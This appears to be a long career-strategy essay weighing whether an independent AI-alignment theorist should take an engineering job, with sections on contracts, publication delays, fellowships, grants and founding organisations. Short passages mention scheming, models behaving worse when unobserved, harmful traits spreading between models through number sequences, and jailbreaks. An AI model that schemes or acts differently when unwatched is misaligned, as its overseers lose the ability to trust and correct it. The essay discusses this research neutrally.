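Occasional contributions take much less time away from a researcher's own work than a job does. Someone who spends ten hours a week on a software library has most of the week left, can stop at any time, and may be improving a tool that their own experiments need.

Maintaining the library is a bigger commitment. Each new model may need support, each change in the underlying software may break something, and users keep reporting faults. A maintainer who ignores them for three months to work on a theory will lose some of the goodwill the work was supposed to earn. Users will also come to know the maintainer as the person who looks after the library, much as happens to infrastructure engineers.

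Theorists have the most to lose from volunteering as engineers. Software brings feedback within days, but the LessWrong interview *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI alignment over bio* warns that theorists can struggle to get any. A researcher who has waited a year for someone to read a theory may therefore find it hard to return to that work after engineering.

Bloom's interests did move away from the inner workings of decision transformers. He now describes his team's concerns as monitoring and auditing AI systems and detecting scheming, where a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. He may have decided that these newer questions matter more, in which case the change would count in the route's favour.

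## What happens to the researcher's own agenda?

Bloom may have moved on from decision transformers because he found more important questions, or because his employer had different ones. Anyone who takes the engineering job will face the same doubt. A job can displace a private agenda by taking up working hours, and the contract may restrict what the researcher does with the rest of their time. Colleagues' assumptions can also gradually replace the researcher's own, and someone who meant to stay for two years may never go back to independent research.

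### Lost hours

A full-time job takes about 40 hours a week, but how much this sets back the researcher's own agenda depends on how they would have used those hours. Mayer found it easy to work more than 50 hours a week at AI Safety Camp, where he mostly solved technical problems with one other person. He thinks he spent over 75% of that time on the best available task. Alone, he struggles with an "addiction to learning random technical stuff", and often realises only later that a topic didn't matter. If a partner makes him at least 15 times as productive, as he believes, he gets less done in 40 hours alone than in three hours with a partner. By his estimate, a job could take all the hours he now works alone and he would still make more progress on his research, provided he met a colleague there who would work on his theory with him on Saturday mornings.

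Someone who works well alone loses much more, and free evenings may not make up for it. One commenter on *Fund me please* described their best mental states as fragile, meaning they were hard to maintain and hard to re-enter at will. Someone like that with two free hours after work may spend the first getting back into the problem. Another commenter relied on a systematic process for reaching insights, and thought that a way of thinking too fragile to survive an interruption needed improving. That person would lose less, as would most experimenters, because their programs can run while they are at work.

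Tiredness also limits what a researcher can do after work. Mayer says he needs ten to twelve hours of sleep, so an eight-hour working day would leave him four to six hours for everything else, including meals and travel. A commenter warned him that even people who love their work can burn out, because the needs they neglect while absorbed in it add up. A researcher who works on a theory until midnight after a day of engineering risks burning out in this way.

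### The contract

Technology companies usually ask new staff to sign over their inventions, keep company information confidential, submit papers for approval and get permission for outside work. They rarely publish these contracts, so an applicant who wants to read the terms before accepting an offer has to ask for a copy.

Many alignment organisations are in California, where section 2870 of the Labor Code limits which of an employee's inventions an employer can claim. An invention belongs to the employee if they developed it entirely in their own time, without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, unless it relates to the employer's business or to research the employer is doing or demonstrably plans to do. An AI company could argue that any theory of intelligence relates to its business, while a company that makes accounting software would have trouble claiming Mayer's. The law therefore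 gives alignment researchers less protection at the employers they are most likely to want to join than it would elsewhere.

For a theorist, confidentiality may matter more than ownership. Nobody can patent a mathematical idea on its own, and a researcher who wants everyone to use a theory may not care who owns it. But after two years in a company, the researcher may be unable to tell which parts of an idea they worked out at home and which they heard in an internal talk, and a careful researcher will then hesitate to publish any of it.

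Approval to publish can also take a long time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Such a delay is more serious for an engineer who plans to leave after two years and needs a public record by then than for someone with a permanent post.

### How freely insiders can speak

A researcher with a private agenda also needs to talk with people outside the company, and the rules are harder to follow there because nobody reviews a conversation in advance. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

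According to the Associated Press, the three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the explanation he received was about the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

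Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies, but either should make an engineer cautious. If OpenAI is right, three safety researchers broke rules about sensitive information that a new engineer would also have to learn. On Korbak's account, people can lose their jobs over contact with outsiders even when it is part of their duties. An engineer who discusses a private theory with old friends in the field couldn't argue that those conversations were part of the job.

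Restrictions can also outlast the job. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After the report OpenAI dropped these terms and released most former staff from them.

### Colleagues' assumptions

A researcher can stop believing in their own agenda even if they still have every evening free to work on it. That may be good if a colleague has found a fatal flaw in the agenda, but it is a loss if the researcher has only absorbed their colleagues' assumptions.

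Robert, a software engineer who in 2022 joined Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, said that people who can't judge alignment research for themselves can defer to someone whose reasoning they trust. He thought this might be better than choosing at random, but warned that it encourages information cascades, in which people copy earlier judgements and stop adding their own.

Cascades can form even when everybody reasons well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team is choosing between research directions A and B, and that each member has private evidence that points to the better one two times in three. The first two members judge for themselves and both choose A. The third has evidence for B, but combined with the first two members' evidence for A, the odds still favour A by two to one. The third member therefore chooses A, and by the same reasoning so does everyone after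 that, including the new engineer. Ten people now agree based on only two people's evidence. When the first two agree, they are wrong one time in five, and the agreement of later colleagues doesn't make that error less likely.

The newcomer can avoid adding to the cascade by stating their own view before hearing the team's. That takes some courage in the first month of a job, especially if the head of the team is famous.

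A study of biomedical research suggests that famous scientists can narrow a field without trying to. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent scientists who died while still active. They compared these scientists' small research areas with similar areas whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the rise had made up for the fall. The rise was greatest among influential papers, at about 38% for the most cited 1%, while papers in the less cited half showed no clear increase.

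The extra papers came mainly from people who had not been active in the area before, rather than from the dead scientist's competitors. They worked on the area's central topics but drew on different earlier research. The stars had not kept them out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the prospect of challenging a star had been enough to deter outsiders. They also found suggestive evidence that fewer newcomers arrived where the star's collaborators formed a close group.

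An engineer who joins a famous alignment researcher's team becomes a collaborator, and in this study the new approaches came from people who weren't the star's collaborators. This partly supports the objection to the job. But the outsiders whose backgrounds the study could trace were on the faculties of American medical schools, so they had posts in science while they tried something new. Only about 1% of the papers came from people publishing for the first time. Outsiders weren't free of the star's influence either, since many stayed away until the star died. Azoulay and colleagues also advise against applying their results to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Mayer's kind of theory probably has more in common with pure mathematics than with medicine.

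### Going back

Career guides for alignment researchers warn that people who take a job to build skills may never switch back to their own research. This can happen even to someone who still believes in their agenda. Colleagues may depend on a project they haven't finished, they may have moved to a home they can't afford without the salary, and their notes on the theory may get harder to follow each year.

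How many people return will depend partly on how much pay they would give up for freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, estimated this by comparing different job offers to the same person. Comparing salaries between scientists would be misleading, because the ablest tend to get both high pay and freedom. His main sample was 164 offers to 66 biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral post and had more than one offer. He recorded whether each employer let its scientists publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether it would let the new hire continue their existing projects.

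Stern found that when the same person received several job offers, the jobs with more freedom paid less, even after he excluded universities. This difference did not appear when he compared offers across different people. Williams's lecture slides, *Scientific workforce* (2015), give a formula for the difference. For a researcher of ability γ, a job with scientific freedom pays γ(φβ − α) more than a job without it. Here β is the extra profit the firm gets from allowing freedom, φ is the researcher's share of that profit, and α is how much the researcher values freedom. Both β and α are measured per unit of ability. If φβ is larger than α, freedom comes with higher pay. Stern's same-person result implies that α is larger, so scientists accept less money in exchange for freedom.

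The sample was small, and these biologists had not yet had time to get used to a company salary. People also differ widely from the average. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, asked how much more an industry job would have to pay if it restricted publishing. Some would give up publishing without extra pay. Those who valued publishing mainly as a way to get jobs wanted less compensation than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge, and more able and better-trained scientists wanted more. If alignment researchers are similar, a theorist who wants to solve the problem is more likely to go back than someone who wrote forum posts mainly to get hired.

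### Does freedom lead to better research?

Displacing a researcher's own agenda harms the field only if researchers do better work when they choose it themselves. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two groups of successful life scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported one group, and the other had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on NIH grants.

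| | Howard Hughes Medical Institute | NIH's standard grant |
|---|---|---|
| What it pays for | A person, who can change direction | A project with defined results |
| Length | Five years, usually renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| After an early failure | A lenient first review; two more years of funding if the institute ends the appointment | Renewal is difficult |
| Feedback | Detailed, from an elite panel, plus annual meetings with other investigators | Comments of varying quality on the application, and little in between |

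Azoulay and colleagues estimated that a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most cited 1% by 96%, after adjusting for differences in scientists' earlier records. Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any they had written before their appointment. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they took bigger risks. Azoulay told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

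Mario Capecchi managed something similar on an NIH grant. In 1980 he proposed three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and urged him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third, had strong evidence within four years, and shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007. Capecchi called it "a big gamble", and we seldom hear from scientists whose gambles failed. He also ran his own laboratory, whereas an engineer who ignored two assigned projects to work on a third would have to explain this to the research lead within a week or so.

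These results support the request by Mayer's admirer to fund the person and let him change direction. Another commenter on *Fund me please* suggested that a funder might feel safer if it could reassess him after a major change. The Hughes institute also gives researchers freedom and reviews their work, but only after five years.

However, the institute chose its scientists, so part of the difference may come from how well it chose. The larger number of failures counts against that explanation but does not rule it out. Its scientists may also have had more money. According to the blog Nintil, the effect may be too large to be true, and the model probably wouldn't work beyond a narrow elite. The institute also provided freedom, security and expert criticism together, so the study can't show how much freedom achieves by itself. Unaffiliated researchers often have freedom without the other two,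 while an engineer has some security and plenty of criticism but little freedom.

### Outsiders and hard problems

Another argument for letting researchers pursue their own agendas is that outsiders sometimes solve problems that defeat experts. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, examined 166 scientific problems that 26 companies had failed to solve and then posted on InnoCentive, a website that offered prizes for solutions. Outsiders solved 49 of them. In one case, a company's specialists could not work out the significance of an abnormality found in a research programme. An expert in protein structure, who would not normally have seen a toxicology problem, solved it with methods common in her own field.

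Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed people who had submitted solutions and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise on a scale from one to seven. Each step further away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, so six steps, from the middle of one's own field to well outside it, would raise them by about 22%. The estimate was only weakly significant, so chance could explain it.

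Selection could also explain why people from distant fields did better. Women in the survey also did better than men, and Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women may have entered only when they were very confident of their solutions. People from distant fields may have been just as selective about which contests they entered. A chemist who enters a biology contest has usually noticed something that makes the problem look solvable.

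Little of this applies to a private theory of intelligence. The companies had described each problem exactly and could test the answers, while alignment researchers disagree about what would count as a solution. The solvers were rarely amateurs, as 65% had doctorates, and nearly three quarters of the winners had built on solutions that they or others already had. Winners spent an average of only 112 hours on their entries, which a person with a full-time job could manage in about eleven weeks at ten hours a week. The study therefore supports publishing well-defined alignment problems more than it supports keeping theorists out of employment.

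### When losing an agenda is a gain

Most private agendas are probably mistaken, as one of Mayer's commenters pointed out. If 98 of every 100 lead nowhere, a job that makes researchers give up their agendas saves 98 people years of work, but it also ends the two agendas that would have led somewhere. So the job is a good filter only if researchers with good agendas are less likely to give up than those with bad ones.

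Colleagues can help by finding mistakes early. One commenter guessed that Mayer might be recreating parts of Judea Pearl's theory of causality. A colleague who knew Pearl's theory could have checked in an afternoon. Robert counts even rejecting a dead end sooner as a success. Manso's economic theory, on which the Hughes study drew, likewise implies that researchers waste more time on ideas that don't work when they lack feedback.

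But the colleague has to know the subject in question. An expert in testing language models may see at once that an experiment lacks a control, but have nothing useful to say about a definition of abstraction. The researcher may then mistake the expert's lack of interest for a refutation.

Research taste also depends on whom one learns it from. The commenter who learned conceptual research from two MIRI researchers had still spent a "ridiculous amount of time" alone, looking for patterns in how to do it. They had also attended a different theorist's training sessions and didn't think they had learned much. If theorists can differ that much as teachers, a theorist who works beside experimenters for two years will probably develop better taste in experiments. That is useful, particularly for somebody who may need to test a theory one day, but the theorist was missing taste in conceptual research.

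Before the job starts, a researcher can write two pages setting out their agenda's main claims, the reasons for them, and what evidence would show each one to be wrong. They can use these pages later to check whether they are learning or conforming. If they have dropped a claim a year later, they should be able to name the argument or experiment that changed their mind. If they can't, they should reconsider the claim.

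### Is the engineering itself worth doing?

The work that replaces a private agenda may be more useful than the agenda was. Robert thought that most people who want to help directly should work on alignment itself, because there were "too few people, trying too few things". An engineer adds to the number of people, but whether they also add to the number of approaches depends on the employer. A tenth engineer on an established project doesn't add a new approach, while a lone theorist might.

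80,000 Hours lists jobs at the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. It thinks such a job can be the best step for some of its readers, even outside the safety teams, because a careful leading company could help to prevent a catastrophe and because staff gain skills and contacts. Some people disagree and think that working at these companies does more harm than good. 80,000 Hours also advises taking enormous care before joining an organisation that might be a huge force for harm.

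Critics reply that a safety team makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and resist stricter rules. They also doubt that safety work is easy to separate from the company's other work. For instance, training a model to follow instructions may make it less dangerous, but it also makes it a better product, and the income pays for a more powerful successor. Some critics want people who worry about AI to refuse these jobs together. They argue that one refusal changes little, but that if the whole community refused, the public would see that it did not endorse the companies' race.

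The common defence that somebody else would take the job is weaker than it appears, because if it is true, joining does less good as well as less harm.

This dispute affects the objection about displacement, because a job that speeds up dangerous AI does damage, while a failed theory only wastes its author's time. "Approximately 0%" could therefore even be too generous. But if 80,000 Hours is right about careful companies, a competent engineer on a good safety team may achieve more than most private agendas would. Nobody has measured either effect, and people who know the companies well disagree about whether the work does more good than harm. The role also matters, since an engineer who tests a model for dangerous abilities contributes less to sales than one who improves its answers for customers. Researchers who remain unsure can avoid much of the problem by applying to a nonprofit or government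 institute that doesn't build frontier models, though it still matters who uses its results.

### Why experiments survive better than theory

The engineer who wants to study how models work out whether anyone is watching is on a team that already studies what models do when unwatched. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of her 40 paid hours go on tests that also bear on her own question, and that she adds five hours at weekends. She then has 15 hours a week for her agenda, along with the company's models and computing power. If Mayer took the same job and worked the same weekends, he would have only the five weekend hours for his theory, and the company's resources would be of little use to it.

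| | Experiments close to the employer's work | Theory far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Part of the paid week counts | Evenings, weekends and holidays |
| Ownership | The employer can probably claim the results | Depends on how broadly the employer defines its business |
| Colleagues | Can check the results and may join in | May lack the background to find mistakes |
| Going back | Skills and data stay current | The researcher has to relearn part of the theory |

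An economic model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, which Williams describes, helps explain the difference. In it, universities let scientists choose their approach, while firms make them follow the most profitable one. Let α now be the chance that a scientist would choose the profitable approach anyway, and z the extra pay they would need to follow one they dislike. A firm has to pay (1 − α)z more than a university. If z is $60,000, the premium is $6,000 when α is 0.9 and $54,000 when α is 0.1. The engineer with the neighbouring question has a high α and gives up little by accepting direction. Mayer's α is close to zero at most alignment organisations.

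The model also explains why employers direct some work more closely. Williams gives the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if all ten stages of research succeed. If each stage has an even chance of success (a figure chosen here for simplicity), the project is worth $5 billion on average at the start of the last stage but only about $10 million at the start of the first, before counting wages. A firm therefore gains very little by directing the first stage compared with the last, so early research is better done in universities, where scientists accept lower pay for their freedom. In AI safety, developing a new theory of intelligence is first-stage work, while testing the safety of next month's model is last-stage work.

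Alignment organisations differ from drug companies, and a nonprofit might pay for early research because no firm will. The model also assumes that scientists can't support themselves, but Mayer could live cheaply at his parents' home and mainly needed whiteboards and a partner. If anything, that makes a directed job a worse deal for him than for the scientists in the model.

The third commenter on *Fund me please* wanted an organisation that would "encompass and support" what Mayer had in mind. Somebody suggested FAR.AI, saying it coordinated independent researchers. FAR.AI's recent job advertisements are mostly for work on existing agendas, which suits the engineer with the related question much better than it suits Mayer.

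An agenda close to the employer's work has a drawback besides ownership. If the engineer's question is an obvious next step, her colleagues might have studied it without her. In that case she would keep her agenda, but the field would have got most of the benefit anyway. If Mayer's theory is any good, perhaps nobody else would develop it, so losing it would be a bigger loss to the field.

### Terms that limit the loss

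An applicant can limit how much the job displaces their own research by negotiating before signing. A four-day week leaves a whole day for the agenda, which is more useful than eight hours spread over four evenings for anyone whose concentration is easily broken. Employers may object, because a part-time engineer can need almost as much supervision as a full-time one. Three months of unpaid leave each year would free a similar amount of time, and a team could schedule it between projects.

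A fixed term makes it easier for the researcher to return to their own agenda, because they leave unless they decide to stay. Eighteen months would give colleagues time to judge the researcher's work before the theory goes out of date. An end date is of little use without money for the period afterwards, so the researcher should decide at the start how much to save each month and live on the rest. The Hughes institute's two years of funding after an appointment ends serve the same purpose, but few alignment engineers can expect anything so generous.

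Permission for outside research should be in writing, because a manager who agreed verbally may later leave. It should name the subject, the researcher's collaborators, and the equipment, which should belong to the researcher. It should also set a deadline for reviewing papers, such as 30 days, after which the researcher may publish. The dispute at OpenAI is a reason to add what the researcher may discuss with outsiders and whom to ask when unsure. No clause will cover every conversation, but a record of having asked is useful if somebody complains.

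Many technology employment contracts include a page for listing inventions that predate the job, and applicants often leave it blank. A theorist should list each existing document there with its date, and ask the employer to agree that the theorist will also own later work on the same ideas done at home. This agreement is harder to get, especially from an AI company, but without it the list protects only a version of the theory that will soon be out of date.

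A researcher who wants to keep their research agenda secret can't describe it on a form that the human resources department will read. They can instead list a title and a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the file containing the agenda. The code changes if anyone alters the file. In a dispute, the researcher can produce the file, and anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the exact text existed when both sides signed.

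Newcomers have little bargaining power, particularly when hundreds of people want the same job. But the biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay for more freedom, and an applicant can propose a similar trade by offering to take four-fifths of the salary in return for a free day each week and a page of written permissions covering their own research. The time to ask is between receiving the offer and signing it, when the employer has already chosen the candidate and would have to reopen the search to replace them.

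## What other ways are there to win a hearing?

A researcher who can't negotiate such terms, or who never gets an offer, still needs money, colleagues and readers. Mayer chose the most direct alternative, asking for a grant to keep working on his own theory.

### Grants for independent work

Independent research can go well. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth (2021) wrote that he was 29, set his own research agenda and would make about $90,000 that year. He published most of his work on LessWrong. Each grant application took him about a day, and a decision usually came about a month later. He thought the best grantmaker for this kind of research was the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported him several times.

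The application took only a day because Wentworth had already made his case in public. One of the fund's managers had told him that successful applicants usually had one of three things: an application that showed they understood the alignment problem and had a real strategy, which was rare; a reference from someone the managers trusted; or work posted online that showed the same understanding. Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on online posts. He advised them to state which problems they considered most important and how they would solve them, to put examples before abstractions, and to ask experienced researchers directly for feedback, because those researchers ignore most posts but are much more likely to answer a request.

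Mayer already had posts and videos online, and following this advice would have cost him only a few weeks of writing.

Another researcher, who commented on Wentworth's post, took less risk in getting started. He wrote about alignment in his free time for about a year while working an ordinary job in industry. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected his application but explained what was missing. Somebody then passed the application around, and a different funder made him an offer a few months later. He quit his job only once he had the new income.

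Wentworth wrote when the fund was complaining of too few good projects. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a LessWrong post based mostly on word of mouth, reported that the reverse was true by mid-2023. One grant round had attracted far more promising applications than it could fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund could no longer afford everything it wanted to support.

In 2026 the main shortage is of people to read grant applications. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reports an estimate that 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they have no time to look at them. If 45 grantmakers give away $300 million a year, each has to place about $6.7 million. At $90,000 per grant, each would have to make 74 grants a year, or one every three or four working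 days, as well as handle all the applications they reject. A single large grant to an organisation that supports twenty researchers uses up the same money with far less reading.

Some funding for outside researchers goes through alignment organisations. In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $2.4 million for several alignment projects by independent researchers mentored by Ethan Perez (Open Philanthropy, 2024). An unaffiliated researcher may now have a better chance of getting a stipend through an organisation like this than a grant directly from a funder.

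Żurek thinks well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety probably comes from Coefficient Giving, which doesn't fund some whole categories of project. A researcher in one of those categories has few other funders to ask. Governments are one option, but they take applications only between fixed dates. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project took applications for its first round from 30 July to 10 September 2025, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*.

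Up-to-date acceptance rates for individual applicants are hard to find. Wentworth guessed in 2021 that a large majority of people who could clearly answer his two questions got funded, but at that time there was more money than people to fund. That may happen again if Anthropic lists on the stock market, and Żurek quotes a prediction market that gave an 84% chance of a listing by the end of March 2027. Even then, foundations would need enough staff to read the applications. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Żurek suspects that foundations can't grow much faster without choosing worse projects.

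A researcher with enough savings doesn't need a grantmaker. The LessWrong user ricraz would like more people who got rich at AI companies to use the money to fund their own research and hire collaborators, and values independence from outside funders. For someone who follows this advice, the engineering job is useful mainly for its salary, and it matters less whether colleagues listen.

### Fellowships

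In a few months, a fellowship offers much of the credibility that a job would. MATS (2026) advertised a ten-week programme, from 28 September to 4 December 2026, that paid $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing and covered housing, meals and travel. By the end, a mentor has seen enough of a fellow's judgement to write the calibrated reference that employers want, whereas a research lead might need a year to see as much of an engineer's.

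Former fellows do value the reference. MATS (2026) asked alumni in the third quarter of 2025 how the programme had helped them. Better research or technical skills were named by 32 people, a stronger CV by 30, professional connections by 24 and a reference from their mentor by 21. Skills were the most common single answer, so MATS's conclusion that connections and validation mattered most is true only if the CV, connections and reference are added together.

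Fellowships are hard to get into. Żurek found that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, reports a rate of around 3%. MATS made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.5%.

The MATS selection process for that summer favoured experimenters. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then scored the rest. About 600 then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. On the track for empirical research, half of the score was for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. Mathematics made up a fifth of technical execution, or 7% of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far from the mentors' work. A theorist with perfect research skills would lose 20 points out of 100 because of this, more than they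 would lose by scoring zero in both mathematics and software engineering. Mayer would have done better to apply to the separate track for theory.

Applications also take time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an earlier MATS application, including a coding test and a work test. It required two references, but an applicant can presumably use people unknown to alignment organisations, such as Mayer's teammates from AI Safety Camp. An applicant can also reuse much of the writing in the next application. Applying again is worthwhile because Żurek thinks hurried reviewers turn away many promising people for fairly random reasons. If five programmes each had an independent 3% chance of accepting someone, applying to all five would give a 14% chance of at least one acceptance. The true figure is lower for a weak applicant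 and higher for a strong one.

MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analysed more than 600 alumni of several fellowships and also found that about 80% went on to work in AI safety. Clay used AI tools and his own judgement to decide who counted, and included only people who had mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, which someone who had left the field would have less reason to do.

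The survey of MATS alumni has a similar problem, because people chose whether to answer. Suppose 123 of a programme's 400 alumni reply, and 90% of those work in AI safety. If only half of the 277 who didn't reply do, the true figure is 62%. MATS warns that its respondents are mostly engaged and successful, and treats the results as an upper bound. Some of the detailed figures also look wrong. For example, the survey lists all 18 respondents from one recent cohort as working at a frontier AI company.

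Future fellows will also face more competition. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, far more than the roughly 1,200 postings of every kind that the 80,000 Hours job board has carried in an average year. Some fellows already have jobs or will take a second fellowship, and not every job appears on the board. Still, even though only one newcomer in twenty completes a fellowship, two thousand fellows can't all stand out by having done one. Employers will probably give more weight to the mentor's opinion and less to the fellowship itself.

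How far fellows can pursue their own agenda depends on the programme. At MATS they apply to a mentor and either propose a project or work one out with the mentor after acceptance, so they can bring their own question if it interests a mentor. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026) describes an eight-week programme that had six places and paid $12,000, in which the organisers set the research direction. Even there, the fellow gives up only two months and can then resume work on their own theory from their notes.

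A researcher can win a hearing by doing original work. For example, fellows at Anthropic trained a model on sequences of numbers written by another model that preferred owls. The trained model came to prefer owls too, although the sequences never mentioned birds. Harmful traits spread in the same way, provided both models had the same base model. A stranger can understand and check that result, so someone who helped to find it can more easily get a reply to their next email.

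### Founding an organisation

Marius Hobbhahn argued in 2023, soon after starting Apollo Research, that the field needed more organisations because the existing ones didn't have room for all the able people who wanted to join. He conceded that he was biased as a new founder, and that it is normally much wiser to join an organisation, learn from its staff and help it grow. But he and others were turning away many good candidates, and he guessed that there were two to twenty times as many good candidates as places. The low figure counted only people who could contribute within a month, while the high one included those who would need up to six months with decent mentoring.

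He thought the field would lose little even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because many of their staff would otherwise have had no job in it. He answered the objection that mentors were scarce by saying that people become mentors by mentoring, and that many juniors could start doing so earlier than they do. Others might object that good research agendas were also scarce, but he thought a new team could spend a year repeating or extending other people's work until it had ideas of its own.

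Mayer already had an agenda and lacked only an organisation. Founding a small organisation is the surest way for a Connector to work on their own ideas with colleagues, since in most small organisations the founder is the Connector. Hobbhahn recommended starting with two to five people for six months to see whether they work well together. He wanted funders to offer such groups $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year. Mayer's request, for two people and about $90,000 a year, was close to the smallest version of this.

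Founders have more help now than in 2023. In January, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reported the view of Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, that there was a lot of room and money for new organisations, especially businesses in AI security and interpretability. Several incubators now support founders, and MATS added a track for them this autumn.

None of this has ended the shortage of supervisors that Hobbhahn hoped new organisations would relieve. Żurek guesses that at most a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year, that fewer survive and that perhaps only a handful achieve much. She had been around the field for only four months, and says she found no solid evidence on whether it has too few founders. She also says that incubators and funders usually want founders who already have credibility, which people usually get through the same fellowships and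 research jobs that those founders hoped to avoid.

Founders choose the agenda, but they also have to spend time raising money, hiring people and running payroll, and an investor will eventually expect a product. Mayer found a single grant application painfully slow to write, so he would need a co-founder who enjoyed that work. He might do better to look for someone else's new organisation that pursues unusual ideas. Resolution, for instance, is a new nonprofit that is hiring people to pursue a portfolio of neglected research bets (interview with the founder in Reed, 2026).

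### Borrowing a team

An outsider can also persuade an organisation to do the engineering for them. AE Studio, a software consultancy with 160 staff, has built a research team of 25 around this idea. According to its job advertisement, *Alignment Scientist Engineer*, an outside "visionary" who has an idea but no capacity to test it talks to the team once a week. AE's staff do everything else, including any hiring and management. The company also directs its own projects, and prefers ideas that other funders neglect. It argues that each idea may have only a small chance of mattering, but that trying many makes a success much more likely.

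Early this year AE Studio invited researchers to apply for six two-week trials funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Each researcher would give about two hours a week and receive $1,000 and more than 60 hours of engineering. The most promising project could continue for three months. Applicants wrote 500 words and needed less than ten minutes for the form.

In this arrangement, the researcher spends two hours a week on their own question while others run the experiments, rather than 40 hours a week on somebody else's question. The engineer who wanted to study how models detect whether they are being observed could have learned within a fortnight whether the idea was promising, and would have had a result to show.

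But the idea had to be testable with a fortnight of engineering. An outside directory entry on AE Studio, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, lists theorists who could use engineers among the people AE Studio works with, so theory is not excluded. Mayer's theory, though, was not yet developed enough for an engineer to build, and he wanted a partner to think with all week, which a weekly call would not replace. The collaborators AE Studio names come from places such as Anthropic, Redwood and Princeton, where people have more ideas than time and already have a hearing.

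Some readers objected to the source of the money. One said that armed forces were the worst possible users of AI and that a safety forum should not help to recruit for them. Others replied that the military would build AI anyway, and that it would be less safe if alignment researchers stayed away. Another reader asked whether the researcher, AE Studio or the government would own the code. Anyone considering such an offer should get that answer in writing, as with an employment contract.

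FAR.AI, which a commenter suggested to Mayer in 2024, had a similar origin. It began as the Fund for Alignment Research, which hired contractors to help researchers, most of them in universities. It offered engineers $50 to $100 an hour. At those rates, the 60 hours in one of AE Studio's trials would cost $3,000 to $6,000, which some researchers could pay themselves. Open Philanthropy's grant for independent researchers also arrived in 2024, so the suggestion was sensible. But the researchers the Fund helped had Perez as a mentor, so they were probably doing work that he could judge.

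### Doing work that companies will use

Researchers can influence an AI company without joining it. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025 and released this June, Rohin Shah explained how outsiders can get Google DeepMind to use their research. He advised them to contact someone at the company before starting, describe the plan and ask whether the result would be useful. Surprisingly few people do this. Shah gets too much email to reply to much of it himself, but he thought most of the people who report to him would be fairly excited to talk.

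The company also has to care about the problem. A year or two earlier, many researchers had published jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and concluded that companies could not align their models. Shah said that Google DeepMind had not even tried to stop jailbreaks at the time, because its models were too weak for misuse to be a serious worry. Now that its models are stronger, the company would gladly use research on defences.

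He also wants outside work to offer either a solution or a way of measuring something. Shah told Wiblin in an interview that the standard is so practical because Gemini is a single model that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to answering quickly in many languages. A change that improves safety can damage any of the others, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. A proposal has a better chance if its author has already measured how much computing power and delay it adds, and if it doesn't need several teams to cooperate. Shah considers datasets, tests and monitors relatively easy to adopt.

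An outsider could, for example, build a test of whether models behave worse when nobody is watching, control for prompt length, and run it on publicly available models. They could then put together training examples meant to fix the problem, and show that a model trained on them behaves better when unwatched and is no worse at coding or at following harmless requests. Shah said he would find such evidence fairly compelling. He would also want to know whether something simpler works, such as one extra line in the model's instructions. Academics tend to compare an elaborate method with a simple one they haven't tried hard to get right, because journals reward novelty.

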